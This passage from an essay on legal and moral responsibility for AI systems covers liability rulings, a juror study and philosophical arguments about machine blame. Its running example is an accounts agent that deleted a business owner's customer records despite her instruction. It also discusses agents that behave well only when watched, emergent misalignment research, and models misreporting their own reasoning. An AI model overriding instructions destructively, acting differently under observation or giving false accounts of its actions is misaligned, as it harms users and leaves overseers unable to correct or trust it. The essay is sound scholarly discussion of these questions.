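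None of this helps the owner recover the value of her customer records. The directive covers the destruction of data, including the cost of restoring it, but only for natural persons and only for data "not used for professional purposes". The European Union excluded professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. If the agent had wiped the family photographs from her private laptop, she could have claimed the cost of recovering them, provided she had no other copy. For the customer records, she has to rely on her contract with the vendor or on other national law, such as negligence.

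### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

A company may also be liable for what its machine tells people, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

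Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

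Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often attribute these words to the airline, but they are his interpretation of its argument. The airline's actual argument was perhaps even stranger, since companies are normally liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

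Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another or to check one against the other. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

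The decision does not bind other courts or settle harder cases. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so Rivers did not have to consider whether anyone could have predicted its answer. He also based liability on a lack of care, so a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

His reasoning would help the owner if the agent had told her it kept copies of everything, and so she had stopped making backups. She could then treat the assurance as the vendor's own. The agent's apology gives her no such claim, because she lost nothing by relying on it.

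### "The AI did it by itself"

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature added the section through a bill, AB 316, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the vote, acknowledged that no one was known to have won a case with this defence. The bill's supporters wanted to bar the argument before companies could develop it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet worried that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The bill's final section lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether other people were at fault.

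A Californian defendant therefore can't use Sparrow's argument that the machine's own choice relieves people of responsibility, but can still use Matthias's, by offering evidence that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. In the careful version of the deletion, the vendor could win a negligence case by proving that it had no reason to expect the fault, without mentioning the agent's autonomy. The section also applies to people who use AI, so if the owner's customers sued her, she couldn't blame the agent either.

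In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly passed an act on automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. If such a decision, made on or after 1 January 2027, leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation.

Suppose an employer uses a screening program that unlawfully rejects older applicants. If the developer marketed the program for hiring, both companies may be liable. If the developer sold it for scheduling shifts and the employer decided on its own to screen applicants with it, the developer is not liable under this rule. Using an automated system is not an excuse, and a contract generally cannot make one company pay for the other's part in the discrimination. The rule assigns no fault to the machine. It would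 not help the owner, because her case does not involve discrimination.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

All these rules put liability on people and companies. The law could instead make the AI system itself a *legal person*, an entity that can hold rights and duties, be sued and owe damages. Companies are legal persons, and this doesn't imply that they have feelings. Likewise, making the accounts agent a legal person would allow the owner to sue it, but wouldn't show that it deserved her resentment.

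In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund, and a legal status under which the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The resolution was not binding. In an open letter the following year, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields objected that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because a status modelled on human beings would bring human rights with it, and a company has people who direct and represent it.

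The European Union has since made manufacturers liable for defective AI products instead of granting AI legal personhood. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further and passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects.

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. A human trustee who mismanages the property may have to pay for the loss, but an AI system would have no money to pay with. Solum answered that the system could be insured. Christian List argued in 2021 that the AI systems he compares to organised groups might qualify for limited rights and legal personhood. He thought regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability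 to someone else.

Legal personhood for the agent is most attractive in the version of the deletion case in which everyone was careful. If the agent had its own insured fund and had to pay for any damage it did, the owner could recover her loss without proving that anyone had been careless.

The main objection is that personhood would shield the people who profit from the machine. Shareholders normally risk only the money they put into a company. If the vendor could set up each agent as a separate legal person with $5,000, and the owner lost $40,000, she would recover $5,000 while the vendor kept its profits. The Senate Rules Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that those who have profited from developing AI might avoid liability for the harm it causes. Bryson had the same danger in mind when she compared intelligent legal systems with shell companies.

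This is a strong objection to personhood that *replaces* the maker's liability. It is weaker if the vendor remains liable and the agent's fund adds to the money available. But then the benefit comes from the fund or the insurance rather than from personhood, and a legislature could simply require the vendor to buy insurance. Personhood is also unlikely to help when nobody can find the operator, as Shambaugh at first could not after an agent attacked him on its blog. An operator who hides his identity is unlikely to register his agent and pay into a fund for it. As a way of compensating victims, legal personhood seems to add little to strict liability and compulsory insurance.

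### What do jurors do with the machine's share?

American jurors often have to divide fault into percentages, which the judge uses to calculate what each party pays. Jurors who think the machine was at fault have to assign its share elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues studied where that share goes. They recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, through the online platform Prolific. Each person judged two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000.

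One of the cases resembles the owner's. A shopkeeper and a restaurant owner share a server. The shopkeeper manages it and has ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. To free up space, the system deletes old data without asking, most of which belongs to the shop.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that developed and deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

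Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants gave it some fault in about 37 per cent of answers about the deleted data, but in under 10 per cent of those about a weight-loss plan, where the AI's advice had been safe. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Participants' tendency to attribute minds to the AI systems they used in daily life hardly predicted their answers.

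In the earlier experiments on fertiliser and bombing, participants might have blamed the machine because they had no chance to blame its maker. Here participants could blame the maker, and a substantial minority still assigned some of the blame to the machine. This may be partly because the form listed the AI as a possible culprit.

Three participants at first divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15 per cent differently. The last column shows what the company would owe if each defendant paid only for its own share.

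| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Victim and user take more, company less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

The three shares in the second row are the original shares divided by 0.85, the fraction of the fault that did not belong to the AI. The company's share rises from 40 per cent to about 47 per cent.

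Whether blame has "leaked" from the AI to the victim or user depends on which row is the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues first assumed that the company should take the AI's whole share. By that standard, the second and third rows both show leakage, as did 71 (73 per cent) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. They then assumed that the other parties' shares should grow in proportion. By that standard, only the third row shows leakage, as did 26 (27 per cent) of 95 answers. They excluded two answers from the second count because these gave the AI all the fault, leaving no other shares to scale up. They ignored very small shifts in both counts.

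The 73 per cent figure is informative only if the company should answer for everything its system does. Many people would accept that, but someone who crosses the AI off the list and scales up the other shares in proportion has not decided to blame the victim. American courts commonly use the same method when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. The 27 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that people actively moved blame towards the victim or user. Some of them may just have changed their minds about the original split, though, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

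Either kind of leakage can cost the victim money. In the third row, if the user has nothing, the victim gets only the company's $30,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose *joint and several liability* for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, which would let the victim make the company pay the whole $75,000 that it and the user owe together. The European Union's directive already requires this option when several companies are liable under it for the same damage. Joint and several liability cannot restore the $15,000 that the victim lost when his own share of the fault rose from 10 to 25 per cent.

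Jurors might find a blameless company slightly at fault just so that the victim could collect. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the percentages of fault they had assigned would affect compensation, and could revise them. Among those who learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the shopkeeper's share from 50 per cent to 49, just enough to save his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

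These participants answered alone and online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with, so a real jury might decide differently. Still, the owner's three-month-old backup could reduce what she recovers. When participants could not assign fault to the AI, they gave the shopkeeper who had ignored the backup emails an average of 41 per cent of the fault. With that share, the owner could recover at most 59 per cent of her loss, and she would get nothing in a state that bars any victim who is partly at fault.

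## Can a machine act with good or ill will?

Whatever a court awards her, the owner's resentment of the agent is justified only if the agent acted with ill will or indifference.

Before something can act with ill will, it has to be able to act. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent needs states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals, and the capacity to act on its goals in line with its beliefs. A woman who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets these conditions. The accounts agent probably does too, since it registers which files are on the server, works towards balanced accounts, and moves or deletes files along the way.

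Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, a method he called the intentional stance. List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. The intentional stance doesn't help us predict volcanoes, but it often works very well for software agents.

Toddlers and dogs are also agents in this sense. A two-year-old who knows where the biscuits are may push her brother off a chair to reach them, but we don't conclude that she holds him in contempt. List agrees that moral agency requires more. As Gogoshin summarises his view, a responsible agent must be able to make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them correctly, get the information needed for those judgements, and control what it does.

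Free will isn't enough for good or ill will either. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an agent has free will if it has alternatives to choose from and its own beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A paper by Frank Martela, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News, applies these conditions to agents built on language models and finds that they have "functional free will". But complex animals also have the kind of agency List describes, and a fox can freely choose which henhouse to raid without wronging the hens.

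### The taxi that runs a man over

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think that some machines meet the conditions for blame in the attributability sense. They begin with a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he sees a man lying in the road, and the lane is too narrow to drive around him. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody is watching. Stopping would take time, so he drives over the man.

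Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit. In the same lane it detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, infers that driving over him is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so. Travis is plainly ruthless. One might reply that Travis really doesn't care about the man, whereas "not caring" is only a figure of speech for Tesber. Altehenger and colleagues try to show that it is literally true of both:

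1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if it acted that way because it wanted something bad or wrong for its own sake, or because it lacked a desire for something good or right.
2. AI systems can want things for their own sake.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber drove over the man because it lacked that desire.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for driving over him.

Altehenger and colleagues take their opening premise from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder and do not fully defend it. Other philosophers think that caring about something requires a disposition to feel emotions about it, or depends on judgements about what one ought to do. Altehenger and colleagues avoid claiming that machines have emotions or make such judgements, so their argument depends heavily on treating care as desire.

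They argue that machines can have desires by going through the main theories of desire. On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it calculates will increase profit. Tesber cannot express its calculations in language, but denying that they are beliefs for that reason would also deny beliefs to babies and some people with severe aphasia. A related theory identifies desires with states whose function is to cause such goal-directed behaviour. Evolution and learning give animals states with functions, and designers can give them to machines.

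Arpaly and Schroeder hold a *reward theory* of desire. In their example, Louis is learning to dance with Ella, who smiles when he steps correctly. Her smile triggers a learning signal in his brain, which makes him more likely to repeat the step. According to the theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system treats smiles as rewards. Many AI systems learn from rewards by a comparable process, so on this theory they would have desires too. The theory least favourable to machines ties desire to feelings of pleasure and displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues say only that nobody yet knows which physical systems can have feelings.

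An agent can lack a desire without acting *because* it lacks that desire. If crops fail in a drought, we can say that they failed because the rains didn't come, but not that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. This is because the rains could easily have come. Similarly, the missing desire explains what Tesber did only if Tesber could easily have had that desire and would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber could easily have had it, because its engineers might have programmed it in or Tesber might have learned it.

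They use the same point to answer the objection that their argument would make toddlers and dogs blameworthy. A toddler also lacks sophisticated moral desires, but biology prevents her from having them yet, so their absence does not explain what she does.

Oddly, this answer makes Tesber blameworthy and the toddler not, because somebody could easily have made Tesber better. That is an excellent reason to blame the engineers, but it is harder to see why it should count against Tesber. Another company's taxi, running on old software that nobody could modify, might escape blame for the same act. Altehenger and colleagues say that if they are wrong about toddlers, calling toddlers blameworthy would not be so bad, since the word implies nothing about punishment. But then calling Tesber blameworthy also means less than it first seemed to.

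They have a better answer to Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who argue that robots cannot be responsible because their goals and values come from engineers, much as a manipulator might implant values in a person. Travis may be ruthless because of a terrible childhood, or even because neuroscientists tampered with his brain. That might make it unfair to punish him, but it would not make him any less ruthless. Likewise, if Tesber can be ruthless at all, it can be ruthless because it was programmed that way.

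Whether the argument applies to the owner's case depends on why the agent deleted the records. If it mistook them for temporary files, the mistake explains the deletion. If it registered that they were customer records and that she had told it not to touch them, but deleted them anyway to finish sooner, a lack of concern is a better explanation. Tesber's story, like Jarvis's, stipulates all the facts of this kind. Even if the owner could establish them about her agent, the argument would entitle her only to judge it reckless and disapprove of it. Altehenger and colleagues deliberately leave resentment out of the kind of blame they defend.

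### Is reliable good behaviour enough?

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sets a weaker requirement than having desires. Like Strawson, Gogoshin starts from practices such as blame and praise, and looks at what they actually respond to and encourage. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment may deter him from doing it again. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anyone resented it, so the resentment only adds an unpleasant consequence. If he keeps his promises after that to avoid the consequence, he will look just like someone who keeps them because promises matter, and people will rarely ask about his motive.

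Gogoshin concludes that our practices mostly train people to behave well and have little power to make them act for moral reasons. The practices therefore require the ability to behave reliably in line with moral norms. A robot with this ability would be a responsible agent. It would also be a member of the moral community, if responsibility is what admits someone to it. The robot's makers would have programmed it to comply, but Gogoshin thinks parents and teachers partly program people too, through reward and disapproval.

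Gogoshin concedes that rule-abiding robots would lack *moral autonomy*, the ability to act on moral reasons that one has recognised for oneself. They also could not feel guilt or be forgiven, so blaming them might produce a "blame vacuum" and make them scapegoats. It might never be appropriate to blame them actively, even if they were responsible. Gogoshin also leaves open whether engineers can turn moral norms into something a machine can follow, which such robots would require. Gogoshin suggests that social institutions should make amends on behalf of robots that cannot, as they should for people who are unable to.

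The argument's main weakness is the inference from what people can observe to what they are responding to. A doctor sees only a rash and a fever but treats the infection causing them. Similarly, we see only behaviour but may blame people for the disregard we infer from it. Gogoshin accepts that we ask about motives after wrongdoing, but thinks this mostly affects how we punish, not how we first react. The fertiliser experiment suggests otherwise, because participants' blame depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

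Strangely, the standard also exempts from responsibility any machine that constantly misbehaves, since Gogoshin holds that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility. An accounts agent that behaved perfectly for a year and then deleted the records could be responsible for the deletion, but one that deleted something every week could not. Someone who thinks blame concerns the will would find the second agent at least as good a candidate for blame. The standard may be a sensible test of whether we can rely on a machine, but a machine could pass it without any regard for anyone.

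### Reasons to exempt machines

Tollon (2022) argues in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* that AI systems are exempt from responsibility in each of Shoemaker's senses. A psychopath may be unable to appreciate why what he did was wrong, which arguably makes it inappropriate to resent him, but we can still despise his character and expect him to give reasons. Tollon thinks even those responses are inappropriate towards a machine.

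Tollon argues that nothing machines do is attributable to them, because they don't care about anything and any values they "stand for" come from the people who designed and deployed them. Tollon says they are not answerable either. An AI system that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, for example, can explain how its output came about but cannot justify it. Tollon also thinks that AI systems are not accountable, because they cannot weigh people's interests or take anyone's perspective.

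Tollon limited these claims to the AI of the time, and the one about explanations fits current AI least well. A video service does not justify a recommendation by merely listing the programmes that led to it. The accounts agent's apology does more, because it acknowledges that the owner's instruction should have counted in the agent's decision. To exempt the agent from answerability now, Tollon would have to argue that such apologies do not express any judgement that guided the agent's actions.

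Tollon disagrees with Altehenger and colleagues about attributability mainly because they understand caring differently. Tollon follows Shoemaker in connecting caring with emotion, while Altehenger and colleagues reduce it to desire. The point about designers does not settle the dispute, because values can belong to someone whatever their origin, as Altehenger and colleagues argued about Travis. If caring requires feeling, whether machines can be responsible in this sense will depend largely on whether they can feel anything.

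Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* gives a different reason to disagree with Gogoshin. Ho grants for the sake of argument that robots may behave as well as people, and even that this makes them moral agents in a thin sense. But people by default take part in relationships in which they expect good will from one another, even from strangers. If a woman falls on the stairs and a stranger walks past without a glance, she has some reason to resent him. Ho argues that these relationships also give people reasons to act that robots do not have.

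In Ho's main example, Tom is seriously ill and has decided, after much thought, to end his life. A passer-by named Rachel stops him. Tom may resent her for overriding his decision, but she acted out of care, and he can blame her, hear her explanation and perhaps forgive her. If a robot stops him, there is no will behind the act for him to resent. Ho concludes that Rachel has a reason to intervene that the robot lacks, even if both interventions are justified.

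The comparison isn't quite fair, because the robots in Ho's story are everywhere and stronger than people, while Rachel happens to pass by. Some of the horror may come from living among guards one cannot escape, which could be horrifying even if the guards were human. A better comparison would use a single robot that happened to pass by.

Ho also applies the argument to robots that blame people. T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is partly to judge that what they did has damaged your relationship with them. If a couple are quarrelling in a shopping centre, a woman who tells them which of them is right is meddling. But if they are shouting, she can object that they are being inconsiderate to her. According to Ho, a robot on an errand can't make that complaint, because it isn't a person and nobody has been inconsiderate to it.

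But Ho stipulates that the robots in question have no emotions and are not persons. If someone replies that good enough behaviour would show that a robot has good will, Ho answers that such a robot would be a person, so the argument would not apply to it. The argument therefore shows why behaviour alone might not be enough, but it does not show that any actual machine lacks a will.

### What would regard look like in a present-day system?

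The vendor of the accounts agent may be able to restore the conditions before the deletion and rerun the night many times, which no employer can do with a bookkeeper. The vendor could change one detail at a time, telling the agent that a recent backup exists, that no backup exists, that a customer needs the records for medical treatment, or that someone will read its log in the morning.

If the agent deletes worthless files but stops when the loss would be serious, something in it is responding to what matters to the owner. If it stops only when it expects someone to check, it resembles Travis. If neither the size of the loss nor the chance of a check affects what it does, it may have no capacity to take her interests into account, and Tollon's case for exempting it becomes stronger. The most incriminating result would be that it normally responds to her interests but failed to that night,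 with no mistake to explain the failure. Someone who thinks regard requires feeling would still want further evidence.

Published research on language models suggests what such tests might find. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models made more coherent choices, as if each model ranked the outcomes on a single scale. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found much less stable results when they tested models' cultural values. The answers changed with the way the researchers presented the questions, and a model's views on some issues did not predict its views on others.

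These findings are compatible, because a model can keep a consistent ranking within one format and change it in another. But we would hesitate to say that a bookkeeper cared about his customers if his concern depended on the layout of a questionnaire. The accounts agent's handling of files is also better evidence than its choices in a survey.

Training can change a model's apparent values quickly. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that the user had not been told about. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI should enslave humanity. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent purpose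 of the code mattered. This is some evidence that the model had a disposition resembling character, more general than a coding habit, and that a fairly small amount of training can replace it.

Other experiments bear on whether the owner should believe the agent's explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint, on average, 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

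Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match the process they had found.

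Companies have since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date. People also invent reasons for what they have done, as Gogoshin points out, and we still hold them responsible. On Smith's view, an agent can be answerable for reasons it never consciously considered. A false explanation therefore does not show that the agent had no reasons, but the owner should not rely on the apology to find out what they were. She would learn more by repeating the night under different conditions.

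### The model, the running copy and the character

Even if the tests show a clear pattern of disregard, the owner would still have to decide what had disregarded her. It could be the language model in the vendor's product, a large set of numerical weights that thousands of other customers may also be using. It could be the one copy of the model that a computer ran on her accounts on the night of the deletion. Or it could be the character whose messages she reads, a polite assistant with a name and a consistent manner.

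The model is the best candidate for having lasting dispositions. If copies of it regularly override instructions, calling the model reckless gives other customers useful information. But the model as a whole did not encounter her records, and thousands of its other copies may have worked carefully that night. Holding all of them responsible for the deletion would be like blaming every graduate of a bad school for what one of them did.

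The running copy has the closest connection to the deletion because it received her instruction and issued the command. But it may have stopped running before she woke up, so anything she says to the agent in the morning may go to a new copy. That copy can read about the deletion in the log, but only as a new bookkeeper could read about his predecessor's mistakes.

Resenting the character may seem natural, because it is what talks to her. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot is better understood as playing a part. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then has the system generate its reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. The character's remorse might similarly be part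 of a plausible performance, with no earlier attitude behind it. But a part is harder to dismiss as pretence if the system plays it consistently and it governs what the system does with real files.

List's work on companies suggests another answer. He thinks we have good reason to treat a group as an agent if we cannot explain its behaviour well without doing so, even though its members come and go. By the same reasoning, the accounts agent could be the whole system of model, memory, tools and standing instructions, which might persist while the vendor replaced its parts. This fits the way the owner talks about "the agent", and it means that the agent could have acted last night and might still exist today.

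It also means that part of the agent's apparent will may be text that someone at the vendor wrote. Suppose its standing instructions required it to finish every job by six in the morning, and that in repeated runs the same model stopped to ask permission once the vendor removed that line. The model and its instructions together would have put speed ahead of the owner's records, but the model would not have done so without the deadline. The owner would then have a much better reason to resent whoever wrote the deadline, if that person knew what it might lead the agent to do.

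## Does responsibility require consciousness or feeling?

Rerunning the night many times could show the vendor what the agent responds to, but not whether it feels anything. Philosophers say that a being has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it is like to be that being. A woman who touches a hot stove feels pain, pulls her hand away, remembers the stove and warns her children about it. Engineers could presumably build a machine that did the last three things without feeling any pain.

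Consciousness is not enough for responsibility. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) note in *Emotional Alignment* that it may be appropriate to feel frustrated when a baby spills juice on your rug, but not to resent the baby, who cannot yet reason ethically. The disputed case is something that reasons well about right and wrong but feels nothing.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines zombies that give to charity and betray their friends as people do, but never enjoy helping anyone or feel remorse. She thinks algorithms behave like these zombies, but only in some ways.

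Véliz accepts that we can conceive of moral zombies as things that cause harm, as hurricanes do, but not as moral agents. To understand what it means to hurt someone, she argues, one must know from experience what pain is. She also argues that something without feelings cannot value anything. It might store a list of numerically weighted "values", but none of them would matter to it, so it could not act for moral reasons.

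Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a *reason*, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She adds that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons.

That described most software in 2021 fairly well, but it is less true of the accounts agent. If the owner explains that a customer needs his records for medical treatment, the agent may change its plan, though nobody programmed a rule about that customer. Véliz could reply that the explanation is just another input and that the customer still doesn't matter to the agent. But her argument would then depend entirely on the claim about feeling, and no longer on how software gets its goals.

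*When Doctors and AI Interact* agrees with Véliz and adds that responsible agents must be aware of their own capacity to decide, which allows them to regard their actions as their own. A machine without consciousness cannot do this, however independently it operates. If this is right, the accounts agent can produce the sentence "I deleted your records", but it cannot acknowledge the deletion as its own act.

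### Can a zombie do everything a person can?

The philosopher Neil Levy defended the opposite view in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He thinks responsibility requires only *access consciousness*, which means that information is available to an agent for reasoning, memory and action. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Zombies have no phenomenal consciousness.
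2. There is nothing people can do that zombies cannot.
3. People can do whatever is enough to make someone responsible, such as weighing reasons and controlling themselves.
4. So zombies can do it too.
5. So responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness.

Levy actually doubts that anyone is ever responsible, because he thinks luck rules it out. His argument concerns only what responsibility would require.

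Madva objects that the second premise assumes what Levy needs to prove. A zombie can shout that it will never forgive you, but if resentment is partly a feeling, the zombie does not resent you. It also cannot feel anything when it is blamed or praised. Madva finds it absurd to praise or blame something wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it will feel nothing in response. He finds it equally absurd for a zombie to blame people, and thinks it would be especially repugnant if zombies could blame others without being able to feel blame themselves.

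This helps explain why an angry message to the accounts agent might feel hollow. If the agent feels nothing, the owner cannot make it sorry, however contrite its reply. But someone can deserve a reproach that has no effect on them, as the swindler who died last year does. Madva could answer that the swindler was once able to feel reproach, whereas a zombie never is. That difference is real, but someone who agrees with Levy will ask why it affects what the zombie deserves.

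Madva supports his view with two thought experiments. In one, Vera behaves like everyone else, but her moral feelings are reversed, so that blame feels pleasant and praise hurts. Madva thinks we would resent her less for her failings than we would other people for theirs. He admits that she is hard to imagine, since it is unclear how anyone with such feelings could have learned to behave well.

In the other, more useful case, Zed is an ordinary man who has short bouts in which he still acts like himself but experiences nothing. He tearfully tells you how deeply sorry he is for something he did. You later learn that he was having a bout at the time and felt nothing. Madva suggests that you might feel cheated and want to repeat the conversation, and he doubts that Zed apologised at all.

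But if Zed had spent the same bout humiliating you in front of your friends, for reasons he still endorsed the next day, you would hardly excuse him on learning that he had felt nothing. Some people would think his coldness made it worse. Feeling therefore seems to matter more to whether someone has apologised than to whether they have done wrong. Madva can accept this, because he thinks responsible agents need a general capacity to feel, not a particular feeling every time they act. Zed has that capacity, so his case cannot settle whether something that never feels anything can be responsible.

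Madva also cites Shepherd (2015), who asked people to imagine humanoid machines that behaved just like humans but had no conscious sensations. Participants tended to say that such machines would not be responsible for acting badly, but that conscious ones would be. In the experiments on fertiliser and bombing, by contrast, many people blamed a machine. Those stories described what the machine knew or could decide, and participants may have assumed that it had some inner life, or not considered whether it did. Researchers could test this by adding to the fertiliser story that the robot feels nothing, and seeing whether people blame it less.

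Madva concedes that intuitions support both his position and Levy's. Levy argues that consciousness does not matter because it makes no difference to what an agent can do. A follower of Strawson argues that it must make a difference because it plainly matters, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that wants to build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The team can give the robot any capacity except consciousness. Semler breaks moral agency into four necessary capacities and argues that the robot could have each of them.

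A responsible agent must be able to act, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. These often have no feeling attached. A woman who travels to Zurich may take her passport because she believes Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. She may want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but have no special feeling of wanting it.

The robot also needs *moral concepts*, which toddlers lack. Pain is the hardest case for Semler, because something that has never felt pain is missing part of the concept. But the robot could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. She compares the robot to a blind person, who surely has the concept of red despite never having seen it.

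The agent must *respond to moral reasons*. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short way, and choose accordingly. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different. People often feel the pull of such reasons, but they sometimes make moral decisions with detachment, and their feelings can mislead them. Semler concludes that feeling helps humans respond to moral reasons but isn't necessary for doing so.

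Lastly, the robot needs *moral understanding*. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words, follow another person's explanation, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. Véliz would say that this is not real understanding unless the robot has felt something. Semler replies that people constantly understand the moral importance of things they have not felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters, and we can understand why hurting an octopus is wrong even if we have no idea what its pain is like.

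Véliz can reply that all the people in these examples have felt *some* pain. She holds that we need only enough experience to know what pleasure and pain are, not experience of every kind of pain. Semler acknowledges that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her own claim partly speculative. But she asks why a small amount of experience should make such a difference. A woman who has felt only ordinary sadness does not thereby understand severe depression, and a depressed friend might rightly object if she claimed to.

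This is a good reply if experience matters only because it tells us what other people feel. But experience may also give us a reason to care. Semler thinks the robot could care in the sense of wanting others to do well. So the disagreement is again about whether caring is just a kind of desire, as Altehenger and colleagues argued about the self-driving taxi, or requires emotion.

Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible merely because it does not know what being harmed feels like. The accounts agent's apology does not establish that it has the same understanding, because the zombie's knowledge, like that of the robot Jarvis and the taxi Tesber, is stipulated in the story. Semler does not count simple chatbots as moral agents and thinks all machines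 are still a long way from being moral agents.

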